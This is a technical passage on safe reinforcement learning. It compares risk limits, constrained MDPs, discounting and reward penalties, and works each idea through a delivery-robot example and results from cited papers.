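*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) uses a different cost with the same expected total. The cost at each step is the probability that the next state is unsafe. If that probability is always 5 percent, an agent that survives ten steps accumulates a cost of 0.5, even though no violation occurred. The average total over all episodes, including those that end early in a violation, is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, which is exactly the probability of a violation within ten steps.

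### Maximising return under a risk limit

The delivery robot can reach a risk of 0 by waiting until its battery is flat, so minimising risk alone is not very useful. Geibel and Wysotzki let the user choose a limit ω and look for the policy with the highest expected return among those with a risk of at most ω. The user must also choose the states where the limit applies. If these states included the slide, no policy could meet any limit below 1.

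Their algorithm gives each policy the score ξV − ρ, where V is its expected return, ρ its risk and ξ a weight. It starts with ξ = 0 to find a policy with the lowest risk it can, which shows whether the risk limit ω is achievable. It then raises ξ step by step and continues training until the risk exceeds ω.

They tested the algorithm on a 6 by 6 grid in which the 11 cells along two adjoining edges are error states. One goal is next to these edges and the other is in the opposite corner. Each move goes in a wrong direction with probability 0.21. The agent earns a reward of 1 at either goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. Its risk must not exceed 0.13 from any starting cell.

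The policy with the lowest risk had an average value of 0.442. From some cells close to the dangerous goal, it led the agent to the distant goal instead. The policy with the highest return had a value of 0.46, but its risk exceeded the limit in two cells. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with an intermediate policy that met the limit in every cell. Safety required giving up little return in this task, partly because an agent that enters an error state can no longer earn the reward.

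The larger test used a tank that feeds a distillation column in a chemical plant. The column works best when the flow out of the tank is 0.8. At each of 16 steps, the agent chooses an outflow between 0.55 and 1.05 and receives a penalty equal to the square of the outflow's distance from 0.8. The tank starts at a level of 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75, although the inflow varies at random.

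Return and safety conflict here. The level changes by a tenth of the difference between inflow and outflow, and the inflow in the first four steps averages 1.8, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.5. With a constant outflow of 0.8, the average level after these steps is

0.4 + 0.1 × (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 0.74

which is just below the upper limit. With the random variation that Geibel and Wysotzki assume, the level is above 0.75 at that point in about 30 percent of runs. But a constant outflow of 0.8 also has a return of exactly 0 in every run, which is the best possible.

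The tank shows how this definition of risk differs from an older one based on how much the return varies or how low it can fall. By the older definition, the constant outflow has no risk because its return never changes. Geibel and Wysotzki tried a method by Neuneier and Mihatsch that uses the older kind of definition. It found the constant outflow, and changing its caution setting made no difference.

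They also compared their method with an analytical one by Li and colleagues. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Risk limit 0.2 | Risk limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned policy that observes the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned schedule of fixed outflows | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The learned policy that observes the level did best, but it had an advantage over the method of Li and colleagues, which fixes all 16 outflows in advance. The learned schedule, which also fixes them in advance, did better than their method at the looser limit and worse at the stricter one.

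In a harder version, the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within set ranges. The algorithm got the risk no lower than 0.062, so it would have found no acceptable policy if the limit had been 0.05. That doesn't prove that no such policy exists, and Geibel and Wysotzki expect that an agent with more information, such as the inflow rates, could get the risk lower.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

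Problems like these are constrained MDPs, in which the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy a safety constraint, usually a limit on costs. The 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues compares seven forms of constraint, which differ in what they limit. The table shows the main ones, where cₜ is the cost at step t.

| What the constraint limits | Formula | What it permits |
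|---|---|---|
| expected total cost | E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d | very costly episodes, if enough others are cheap |
| probability of ever entering an unsafe state | P(sₜ is unsafe for some t) ≤ δ | unsafe episodes with any number of violations, if they are rare enough |
| expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t | a small chance of a violation at every step, however many steps there are |
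| total cost, with certainty | P(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d) = 1 | costs up to the budget in every episode, and never more |
| cost at each step, with certainty | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t | costs up to the current limit at every step, and never more |

If the cost is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, the undiscounted expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe states per episode. This is a special case of the first row, although the survey treats it as a separate form.

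For the delivery robot, this choice determines whether the restricted room, the ramp or both are permitted. Suppose again that entering the room costs 1 and a crash costs 10, without discounting. The expected total cost is 1 for the room and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the ramp, so a limit of 1 on the expected total permits both. A limit of 1 that must hold with certainty permits the room but not the ramp, because a crash would exceed it. A risk limit of 0.1 permits the ramp but not the room.

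Most research uses the expected total cost. The survey lists 22 works on it and only four on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. One reason is that an expected total cost has the same structure as an expected return, so existing algorithms can handle it with few changes. Wachi and colleagues describe the probability constraint as quite challenging to solve directly and note that most work approximates it or makes extra assumptions. But Geibel and Wysotzki proved that this probability is also an expected total cost, provided that only the first violation incurs a cost and costs are not discounted.

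### The same average with different risks

Suppose policy A commits 100 violations in one of every 100 episodes and none in the others, while policy B commits one violation in every episode. Both average one violation per episode, so they either both meet or both exceed any limit on the expected number. But the risk that an episode contains a violation is 0.01 for policy A and 1 for policy B.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, criticise limits on expected cost because a policy can meet such a limit and still commit violations in every episode. They consider these limits unsuitable for applications such as self-driving cars, where even one collision is unacceptable. They instead require the agent to stay within a safe set for the whole episode with high probability.

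Their argument is convincing if the first violation does most of the harm, for instance because it destroys the robot. But if every violation injures one person, both policies injure 100 people in 100 episodes. Policy A would meet a risk limit of 0.05 and policy B would not, even though they do equal harm. The expected number of violations is the better measure when harms add up.

### Limits at every step

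A low limit on the probability of a violation at each step can still allow a high risk that an episode contains a violation. If the steps are independent, a probability of 0.001 at every step gives a risk of about 0.63 over 1,000 steps. Without independence, the risk can be anywhere from 0.001 to 1. For example, an agent that violates the requirement at every step of one episode in 1,000, and never in the others, has a risk of 0.001. An agent that commits exactly one violation in every 1,000-step episode, at a uniformly random step, has a risk of 1. For both agents, the probability of a violation at each step is 0.001.

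Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues argue in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) that a guarantee for the whole trajectory is usually more meaningful than per-step limits when a task has a fixed length. They explain that per-step limits are popular for tasks that never end because the probability of staying safe forever is zero under mild assumptions.

Mazumdar and colleagues give a proof of this. If the agent has the same chance b of a violation at every step, the probability that one eventually occurs is

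b + (1 − b)b + (1 − b)²b + … = 1

however small b is. They state the result for any policy that meets a limit per step, but the proof needs the chance to stay the same. If it halved at each step, from 0.001 to 0.0005 to 0.00025 and so on, the risk could never exceed 0.002.

To avoid the problem, Mazumdar and colleagues end the episode when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, so the episode's length depends on chance. The limit then applies to the probability of reaching an unsafe state before a goal. The delivery robot fits this description except when it waits until its battery is flat, which is neither a goal nor an unsafe state. It would fit fully if the designer counted a flat battery among the states that end the episode harmlessly.

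### Discounted costs

With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen at step 500 contributes only

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

to the expected total cost. A limit of 0.01 would accept this policy, although its risk is 1. If the same violation happened at step 10, it would contribute 0.90, and the same limit would reject it.

Geibel and Wysotzki also consider a discounted version of the risk, because their algorithm can oscillate when the return is discounted and the risk is not. The discounted risk is never higher than the undiscounted risk, since it gives less weight to late violations. They therefore suggest training with the discounted risk but using the undiscounted risk to check whether a policy meets the limit.

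A weight of 0.007 makes sense if the task really has a 1 percent chance of ending at each step, because the agent then rarely reaches step 500. But if the task always lasts 500 steps, the violation always happens.

### From expected violations to risk

Limiting the expected number of violations can still guarantee a low risk. Let N be the number of unsafe states in an episode. N is at least 1 in every unsafe episode and 0 in every safe one, so its average is at least the share of unsafe episodes:

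P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

By Markov's inequality, if the expected number of violations per episode is at most δ, the risk is at most δ. For example, if an agent averages no more than 0.05 violations per episode, at most 5 percent of its episodes can be unsafe.

A policy that meets a limit on risk can still exceed the same limit on the expected number of violations. Policy A has a risk of 0.01 but an expected number of violations of 1, so it meets a risk limit of 0.05 but exceeds the same limit on the expected number by a factor of 20. The risk and the expected number are equal only if no episode contains more than one violation, as with the delivery robot.

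*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to train robots. For an episode with states s₀ to s_T, it sets the cost of each unsafe state to 1 − δ/(T + 1) and that of each safe state to −δ/(T + 1). Without discounting, the total cost is N − δ, so requiring its expected value to be at most 0 is the same as requiring E[N] ≤ δ. The paper uses the union bound to prove that this keeps the risk at or below δ. Under the union bound, the probability of at least one violation is no more than the sum of the probabilities at each step. That sum is E[N], so this gives the same inequality.

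They also work out how much discounting weakens the guarantee. The upper bound on the risk becomes δ · κ(γ), where

κ(γ) = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻ᵀ) / (T + 1)

With δ = 0.05, T = 500 and γ = 0.999, the bound is about 0.065. With γ = 0.99, it is about 1.5, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. In this case, the policy that is certain to have a violation at step 500 satisfies the constraint, because its discounted violation is about 0.0066 and the discounted allowance is about 0.0099. Mestres and colleagues point out that a stricter allowance can restore the exact guarantee but makes the policy more cautious.

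These episode lengths are realistic. Mestres and colleagues trained a two-legged Unitree G1 robot to walk, squat and crawl in simulated ten-second episodes, with 50 decisions per second, or 500 per episode. Learning tended to stall when the cost depended only on whether the whole episode was safe, possibly because that signal is sparse. They therefore used a cost for each state, which also rewarded the robot for staying well inside the safe set, and found that discounting improved the results.

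In the walking task, Mestres and colleagues' method produced far fewer unsafe episodes than a standard unconstrained algorithm and eventually earned similar rewards. The resulting policies for the humanoid and a small drone also worked on the real machines. However, they acknowledge that the experiments did not meet some of the theory's assumptions, so the theorem does not guarantee the low violation rates. The rates are still evidence that the method works in these tasks.

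### Limits that hold with certainty

In some applications, limiting the average cost is not enough because a single violation may be catastrophic. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) give the example of a Mars rover. They require the cost at every step to stay within a limit with probability 1, even during training. The limit can change over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

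A constraint of this kind can also enforce a budget for the whole episode. The limit on the next step's cost is whatever remains of the budget. If the budget is 3 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 2, the next step may cost at most 1. Since costs are never negative, the agent stays within the budget exactly when it respects all of these limits.

The 2024 survey applies the same idea to expected costs, and concludes that limits on the expected cost at each step are at least as general as limits on the expected total. This is true only if the limits at each step may depend on the policy. Suppose an episode has two steps and its expected total cost must not exceed 1. A policy with expected costs of 0.9 and then 0.1 meets this limit, and so does one with 0.1 and then 0.9. Fixed limits that allow both policies must be at least 0.9 at each step, so they also allow a policy that has an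 expected cost of 0.9 at both steps, a total of 1.8. An engineer therefore can't replace the limit on the total with a fixed list of limits for each step.

A limit that must hold with certainty may also leave the agent with no permitted action. For example, every available action might have a cost of 0.5 when the limit is 0.1. Wachi and colleagues (2023) assume that the agent can then make an emergency stop, which returns it to the start. This is realistic for a robot that a person can pick up and carry back, but not for one already sliding toward a crash. The stop has to come while the robot can still avoid the crash.

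Their agent also has to estimate the costs, so it adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate and takes only actions for which the total is within the limit. If the limit is 0.4, for example, it can't take an action with an estimated cost of 0.3 and a margin of 0.15. The true costs lie within these margins only with a chosen high probability, so in practice the agent satisfies a slightly weaker constraint than the one in the formula. It still committed no violations in their tests on a grid world and Safety Gym, even during training.

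Certainty usually also costs reward, as the 2024 survey notes. It limits the delivery robot to the detour's return of 6.

### The delivery robot with a risk limit of 0.05

Now suppose the robot's risk may be at most 0.05. The ramp, with a risk of 0.1, is too dangerous to take every time. But the robot can take it some of the time. Only its first choice matters, so a policy consists of four probabilities, which we can write as p(detour), p(ramp), p(room) and p(wait). The problem is to maximise

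6 · p(detour) + 9 · p(ramp) + 9.5 · p(room) + 0 · p(wait)

subject to

0.1 · p(ramp) + 1 · p(room) ≤ 0.05

where the four probabilities add up to 1.

The detour returns 6 without any risk. Switching from the detour to the ramp adds 3 to the expected return and 0.1 to the risk, a gain of 30 per unit of risk. Switching to the restricted room adds 3.5 and a risk of 1, a gain of only 3.5 per unit. The robot should therefore spend its whole allowance on the ramp, which it can take with probability 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The best policy takes the ramp and the detour equally often, with an expected return of

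0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5

In 1,000 deliveries, this policy causes 50 crashes on average.

This is a small linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Mazumdar and colleagues use the same approach for larger MDPs. Their unknowns are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state before the episode stops.

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm would not find the mixture, because it considers only policies with one fixed action per state. With the weight ξ, the detour scores 6ξ and the ramp 9ξ − 0.1. The ramp scores higher once ξ exceeds 1/30, but choosing it raises the risk from 0 to 0.1, which exceeds the limit. The algorithm would therefore stop and keep the detour, with a return of 6. Geibel and Wysotzki chose fixed actions for efficiency and to make the agent more predictable, but for this robot, that choice lowers the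 expected return by 1.5.

Limiting the expected number of violations instead of the risk can also reduce the expected return. Suppose a robot that loses its grip on the ramp spends ten steps in a forbidden area and never delivers its parcel, instead of crashing. The ramp still has a risk of 0.1 and an expected return of 9, so the best policy under the risk limit still returns 7.5. But the ramp's expected number of violations rises to 1, the same as the restricted room's, and the room returns more. Under a limit of 0.05 on the expected number, the best policy takes the detour 95 percent of the time and drives through the room 5 percent of the time, which returns only 6.175.

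Chen and colleagues prove a general limit on this loss. Let R be the best return under the risk limit δ, and R′ the best return when the expected number of violations is at most δ. Then

R′ ≤ R ≤ R′ + λδT/(T + 1)

The number λ is large when a slightly looser constraint on the expected number would allow much more return. In the example, an episode on the ramp can have 12 states, so T = 11, and λ is 42. The theorem then bounds the loss by 1.925, and the actual loss is 1.325. When δ is 0, the two constraints are the same, because an expected number of 0 and a risk of 0 both rule out every possible violation.

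Schmid and colleagues show that an optimal policy under a risk limit can always take the form of a mixture like the robot's, a random choice between two deterministic policies. The agent chooses once, before the episode starts, and then follows the chosen policy to the end. One policy is enough if it meets the limit and gives the best return by itself.

If an episode can continue after a violation, these policies also need a record of whether one has already occurred. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) likewise lets policies use information about the trajectory as well as the current state. To limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, Schmid and colleagues need only one extra yes-or-no value, like the flag for the restricted room.

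This extra information can lead to strange behaviour. Once an episode is unsafe, further violations do not increase the risk, so the optimal policy has no reason to avoid them. For example, a robot that accidentally enters one forbidden room would take every shortcut through other forbidden rooms that increases its reward for the rest of the episode. Schmid and colleagues warn that optimal policies can be "controversial" in many applications. If all the safe actions greatly reduce the reward, the policy may choose actions that are likely to cause a violation.

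The robot's mixture raises a similar concern, even though a crash ends the episode. Its risk is 0.05 only before it chooses a route. On half of its deliveries, it takes the ramp, where the risk is 0.1, twice the limit. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the limit is meant to protect. An owner who cares about how many robots break in total may be satisfied, but someone who works at the bottom of the ramp may want the limit to apply to each delivery once the robot has chosen its route.

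In *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2023) set a stricter goal that would exclude the mixture. They look for a deterministic policy that, from every state, maximises reward while keeping the probability of reaching a forbidden state within the limit. They describe this as a hard learning problem with no complete solution. Their own stable method produced overly cautious policies, so they also proposed a looser version. No policy for the delivery robot can meet the requirement in the slide or on the ramp. If the designer applies it only to the states the robot visits, the robot has to take the detour every time.

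## Specifying safety through penalties in the reward

Many designers subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, rather than setting a separate risk limit like the delivery robot's 0.05. An ordinary learning algorithm, which only maximises return, can then learn to avoid such states. How safely the agent behaves depends on the size of the penalty and on the rest of the reward.

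### Functional faults and reward faults

As mentioned earlier, Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish functional faults (an unsafe state occurs) from reward faults (the return is too low). With a threshold of 5 for the return, the delivery robot's episodes look like this:

| Episode | Return | Functional fault | Reward fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| detour to the goal | 6 | no | no |
| ramp to the goal | 10 | no | no |
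| ramp, slide, crash | 0 | yes | yes |
| restricted room to the goal | 9.5 | yes | no |
| wait until the battery is flat | 0 | no | yes |

Neither fault implies the other. A penalty links them by lowering the return when a functional fault occurs. But Zolfagharian and colleagues point out that an episode with a functional fault can still have an acceptable return after the penalty. If the robot loses 3 points for entering the restricted room, that episode still returns 6.5. This is above the threshold and more than the detour earns, so a tester who looked only at returns would miss the violation.

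### Three ranges of penalty for the delivery robot

Suppose the designer charges a penalty C once when the robot enters the restricted room or crashes. The expected returns of its choices become

- detour: 6
- ramp: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × C = 9 − 0.1C
- restricted room: 9.5 − C
- wait: 0

The room is best as long as 9.5 − C is greater than 9 − 0.1C, which means C is below 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The ramp is best from there up to C = 30, and the detour is best above 30.

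| C | Detour | Ramp | Restricted room | Best choice | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 9.5 | room | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8.95 | 9 | room | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 8.9 | 8.5 | ramp | 0.1 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | −0.5 | ramp | 0.1 |
| 40 | 6 | 5 | −30.5 | detour | 0 |

A penalty of 1 keeps the robot out of the room but sends it up the ramp, where it crashes in a tenth of its deliveries. The designer has replaced one violation with another that may be worse. Even a penalty of 10, as much as the best delivery is worth, doesn't change this.

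The threshold of 30 is what the robot gains on the ramp divided by the risk it adds, 3/0.1. The penalty needed to deter the robot therefore grows as crashes become rarer. If the robot slipped only once in a hundred attempts, the ramp would return 9.9 before the penalty, and the threshold would rise to 3.9/0.01 = 390. If it slipped once in a million attempts, the threshold would be about 4 million.

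We can also start from the penalty and work out how much risk it tolerates. If the ramp leads to a crash with probability p, the robot is indifferent between the ramp and the detour when

10(1 − p) − Cp = 6, so p = 4 / (10 + C)

A penalty of 10 therefore makes the robot accept any ramp with a crash probability below 0.2. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend finding such indifference points and comparing them with the risk that people consider acceptable. This is one of eight checks they developed and applied to reward functions for self-driving cars from 19 publications. Most of the reward functions failed this check.

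### A penalty that is always large enough

Thomas and colleagues derive a penalty that works without calculating the return of each policy. In their setting, an unsafe state is absorbing, and the agent receives −C at every step from then on. They assume that every action has only one possible result and that, once a violation has become unavoidable, it occurs within H steps. If the ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the penalty is large enough when

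C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

The proof compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that has to follow a safe one:

1. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most r_max for H steps, followed by −C for ever. With discounting, this adds up to [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations for ever, and earns at least r_min at every step. This adds up to r_min / (1 − γ).
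3. The safe action is certain to be better if the first amount is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives the bound.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is

1/0.99¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.11 for H = 10, and 1/0.99¹⁰⁰ − 1 ≈ 1.73 for H = 100

These numbers look small because the agent receives the penalty at every later step. A one-time penalty with the same effect is C/(1 − γ), which is 100 times as large. It is about 10.6 for H = 10, 173 for H = 100, and 15,000 for H = 500. The longer an agent can delay a violation, the more discounting shrinks the penalty, so the penalty has to be larger.

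The proof has a small error. The paper counts H from the irrecoverable state, but the agent needs one more step to reach that state, so the exponent should be H + 1. For H = 10, this raises the bound only from 0.106 to 0.117.

The bound's assumptions matter more. The designer must know H, or at least an upper limit for it, and actions must not have random results. The delivery robot's ramp violates the second assumption, so the bound can't give the robot's threshold of 30.

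Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random dynamics in an appendix, but it does not work as written. They call an action dangerous if its lowest achievable risk is at least p, and assume that a violation then follows within H steps with probability at least q. Their penalty formula divides by qγᴴ − p. Since they also state that q cannot exceed p, this divisor is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, no positive penalty can then satisfy the inequality. The extension could work with a gap between the risks of safe and dangerous actions, as there is between the robot's detour and its ramp.

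### Testing the bound on simulated robots

A learned model of the dynamics makes errors, so Thomas and colleagues prove a second result for a model that predicts a set of possible next states. If the set always contains the true next state, and the agent judges each action by the worst state in the set, the agent chooses a safe action whenever some action has a worst-case value of at least r_min/(1 − γ). Far from the states the agent has seen, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches that value.

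The algorithm, SMBPO, trains several neural networks to predict the dynamics and uses them to simulate ten steps ahead. It estimates r_min and r_max from the rewards seen so far and updates C with the formula. In practice, it averages the networks' predictions because using the worst case made the agent too cautious. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover the algorithm that was tested.

The tests used four simulated robots: Hopper, Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid. An episode ended when the robot violated the safety requirement by falling over or, for Cheetah, by touching the ground with its head. Over five training runs per robot, SMBPO earned similar or higher returns compared with several safe learning methods that don't use a model of the dynamics, and it had far fewer violations. SMBPO with C = 0 learned about as quickly but violated the requirement more often.

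For Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, the researchers removed the "alive bonus", a constant reward that the standard versions give at each step until the robot falls. A robot that falls loses its future bonuses, so the bonus already works as a penalty for falling. For example, if a bonus of 1 raises the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between 1 and 2, the bound for H = 10 falls from 0.11 to −0.89, so no penalty is needed. With the bonus in place, it would have been hard to tell how much of the robots' safety came from C.

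They also ran SMBPO with fixed penalties. Larger penalties led to substantially fewer violations, but the robots took longer to learn to earn reward.

Later papers have reused the bound. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the same argument to agents that learn only from recorded data. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, add a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. If this estimate is Q, they multiply positive rewards by 1 − λQ and negative rewards by λQ, where λ sets the strength of the effect. With λ = 1 and Q = 0.3, a reward of 2 becomes 1.4. The reward therefore falls as the estimated risk rises, before any violation occurs. They report considerably fewer violations than six other methods on seven simulated robot tasks.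 But the formula also changes the task, because with Q = 0 a reward of −2 becomes 0. Penalties for energy use, for example, disappear wherever the estimated risk is zero.

### Safe value functions

Massiani and colleagues ask whether a penalty can make an agent safe without making it worse at its task. They call a value function safe if every policy optimal under it avoids failure whenever possible and earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. They prove that the value function is safe whenever the penalty exceeds a finite threshold p*.

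The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and an upper limit on how long failure can take once it becomes unavoidable. Every penalty above p* leads to the same behaviour, so the penalty doesn't have to be exact. An agent that stays among the states from which it can avoid failure never receives the penalty, so increasing it lowers only the values of states from which failure is certain.

In one of their examples, a robot drives along a shelf and receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where the reward is 0. If it drives off the near end, it receives +1 per unit of time while it falls, and then breaks. This deliberately bad reward makes falling attractive from some positions. Let τ be the time after which a reward's weight has shrunk to about 37 percent. The smallest sufficient penalty grows roughly in proportion to

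e^(fall time / τ)

Massiani and colleagues set τ to 1, the length of the shelf to 1 and the robot's speed to 0.2. With these settings, the penalty needed is about 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time, 39 if it takes 3 and 295 if it takes 5. They recommend penalising the earliest of several linked failures. Penalising the robot for leaving the shelf instead of hitting the ground removes the delay, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

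They also simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6, and varied only the task reward:

| Task reward | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 at the desired equilibrium, 0 elsewhere | any penalty above 0 |
| 1 anywhere near the equilibrium position, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speeds, plus a charge for using the thruster | 136 |

Under the second reward, the satellite also receives reward while it passes through the right position on its way to inevitable failure. The third lowers the value of some states from which the satellite could still be saved. Both rewards seem reasonable, and nothing about them suggests a penalty more than a hundred times the basic reward.

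Many practical algorithms also reward the agent for choosing its actions randomly. This entropy bonus encourages exploration, and SMBPO builds on an algorithm that uses it. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show that with this bonus no finite penalty reproduces the safe policy exactly, because the agent gives every action some probability. They prove that a large enough penalty brings the agent's policy as close to the safe one as desired, and that above a finite threshold the most likely action is the same as in the constrained problem.

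For the delivery robot, such an algorithm chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's Q-value and α is the weight of the bonus. If α = 1 and we ignore bonuses for later random choices, the robot takes the ramp in about 27 percent of deliveries with C = 40 and in about one in 1,100 with C = 100. If the designer instead deploys a policy that always takes the most likely action, the robot takes the detour in both cases.

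In a grid world with a cliff, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues found that agents with a larger bonus kept farther from the edge, because fewer safe actions are available there. Their most likely routes took longer but were safer when noise disturbed the agents' actions.

### Penalties for random outcomes

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest sufficient penalty when actions can have random results. They don't discount rewards, and they assume that every episode ends and that every unsafe state ends it. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible from every state. Their "Minmax penalty" depends on two properties of the environment:

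- The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end it.
- The controllability K measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For any two policies, take the largest difference between their probabilities of ending safely from the same state. K is the smallest such value over all pairs of policies.

A policy that maximises return is safe if the reward in every unsafe state is below both r_min and

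−(r_max − r_min) · D / K

The penalty is larger if the agent can spend longer in the environment, because the agent then has more reward to gain or lose. It is also larger if the agent's choices have little effect on safety.

Taken literally, the definition makes K equal to 0 whenever two policies are equally safe, as the detour and waiting are for the delivery robot, and the formula then divides by zero. The formula works if we consider only pairs of policies with different risks. Suppose entering the restricted room ends the episode, so the robot fits the paper's assumptions. The smallest difference in risk is then 0.1, between the detour and the ramp. The ramp has the longest expected episode, at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 steps. With rewards between 0 and 10, the Minmax penalty is 10 × 2.1/0.1 = 210.

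A penalty of 210 is seven times the threshold of 30, because the formula has to work for any rewards in this range. If the robot earned 10 at each safe step on the ramp and nothing on the detour, it would need a penalty of 200, so 210 is close to what the worst case requires. With the robot's actual rewards, a penalty of 100 is enough to make it take the detour, so *ROSARL* overstates its result when it claims that any penalty below the formula's value makes the optimal policy unsafe for every task reward.

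D and K are hard to measure, so the agent estimates the penalty during training from the difference between the highest and lowest values it has seen in its value function, which in effect sets K to 1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested this in a grid world with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. They also tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5. As expected, agents with small penalties ended up in the lava, and agents with large ones took longer to learn. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When the researchers made the actions more random, the agent learned a larger penalty, but it also failed more often because it started next to the lava.

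In a harder version of a Safety Gym task, where touching a hazard ended the episode, the researchers' method failed far less often than a standard algorithm and two methods with separate cost constraints, even though the cost limit for those two was set to 0. It also earned lower returns, which the researchers attribute to the robot being rewarded for each movement towards the goal and so losing some reward when it takes a detour. They conclude that a single reward is enough to solve tasks safely, but acknowledge that their approach covers only unsafe states that end the episode and treats all of them as equally bad.

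Minimising risk however much reward is lost can also be undesirable. Suppose the delivery robot had a one-in-a-million chance of a crash on the detour, while waiting remained completely safe. K would then be 0.000001, and the Minmax penalty would rise to 21 million. This would make the expected return of the detour 6 − 21 = −15, so the robot would wait until its battery was flat. With a penalty of 40, it would still take the detour.

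### When ending the episode early pays

In Mountain-Car, crossing the left border needed a penalty because the car could otherwise have crossed it to avoid further negative rewards. *ROSARL* gives a smaller example, a chain of four states. Without randomness, the agent needs two steps to reach the goal, for a return of −2, but only one to reach an unsafe state, for a return of −1. Unless the reward for reaching the unsafe state is below −2, the agent has no reason to prefer the goal. If the last step towards the goal sometimes fails and the agent has to try again, the unsafe state becomes even more attractive.

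In a task without a natural end, the effect can be much larger. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, staying safe forever has a return of −100, so crashing immediately gives a higher return if the one-time penalty is less than 100. The bound of Thomas and colleagues accounts for this. For H = 10, the required one-time penalty rises from about 10.6 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 to about 110.6 when they lie between −1 and 0.

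If episodes never ended, subtracting 1 from every reward would not change which policy is best, because every policy would lose the same amount. When episodes can end, a policy that ends them sooner loses less. A designer who adds a small penalty per step to make a robot finish faster may therefore have to raise the penalty for a crash that ends the episode.

A longer planning horizon can make this worse. Increasing γ usually strengthens the effect of a distant penalty, but it also gives more weight to a long series of negative rewards. Massiani and colleagues note that the penalty needed for their shelf robot first falls and then rises as the horizon gets longer.

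### Choosing and maintaining a penalty

A designer could in theory avoid these calculations by choosing an enormous penalty, but Massiani and colleagues expect very large penalties to cause poor exploration and numerical problems. Their theory relies on the values of safe and unsafe states being independent, but a neural network uses the same parameters for both, so a huge penalty for some states can distort its estimates for others. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for such networks.

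The best penalty size also varies between tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) studies agents with a safeguard that replaces unsafe actions, and trains a separate network on penalties for proposing them. For a simulated quadrotor, only large penalties made learning stable and reduced the safeguard's interventions. A small penalty worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always lay between the start and the goal. The best action for that task was therefore usually unsafe, and the best safe action was at the edge of what was allowed.

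A penalty that works can stop working when the task changes. With a penalty of 40, the delivery robot takes the detour. If its owner doubles the reward for every delivery, the detour returns 12 and the ramp returns 18 − 0.1 × 40 = 14, so the robot switches to the ramp. Its risk rises from 0 to 0.1, although the requirements, the building and the penalty are the same. A risk limit of 0.05 would still have ruled out the ramp.

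A designer can't infer the risk from the return either. At C = 30, the ramp and the detour both have an expected return of 6, but the ramp's risk is 0.1 and the detour's is 0. To know the risk, the designer has to count the violations separately.

Collision penalties also do not apply to near misses. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes some driving rewards with hand-set collision penalties and others whose penalties increase with the car's impact speed or the damage. Under all of them, a car that narrowly avoids a collision scores the same as one that keeps a safe distance.

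Designers can penalise behaviour that is usually risky, but the same behaviour is sometimes the safer choice. Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 publications in their review rewarded or penalised ways of driving instead of outcomes. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes in the reward and keeping hints about how to achieve them separate from it.

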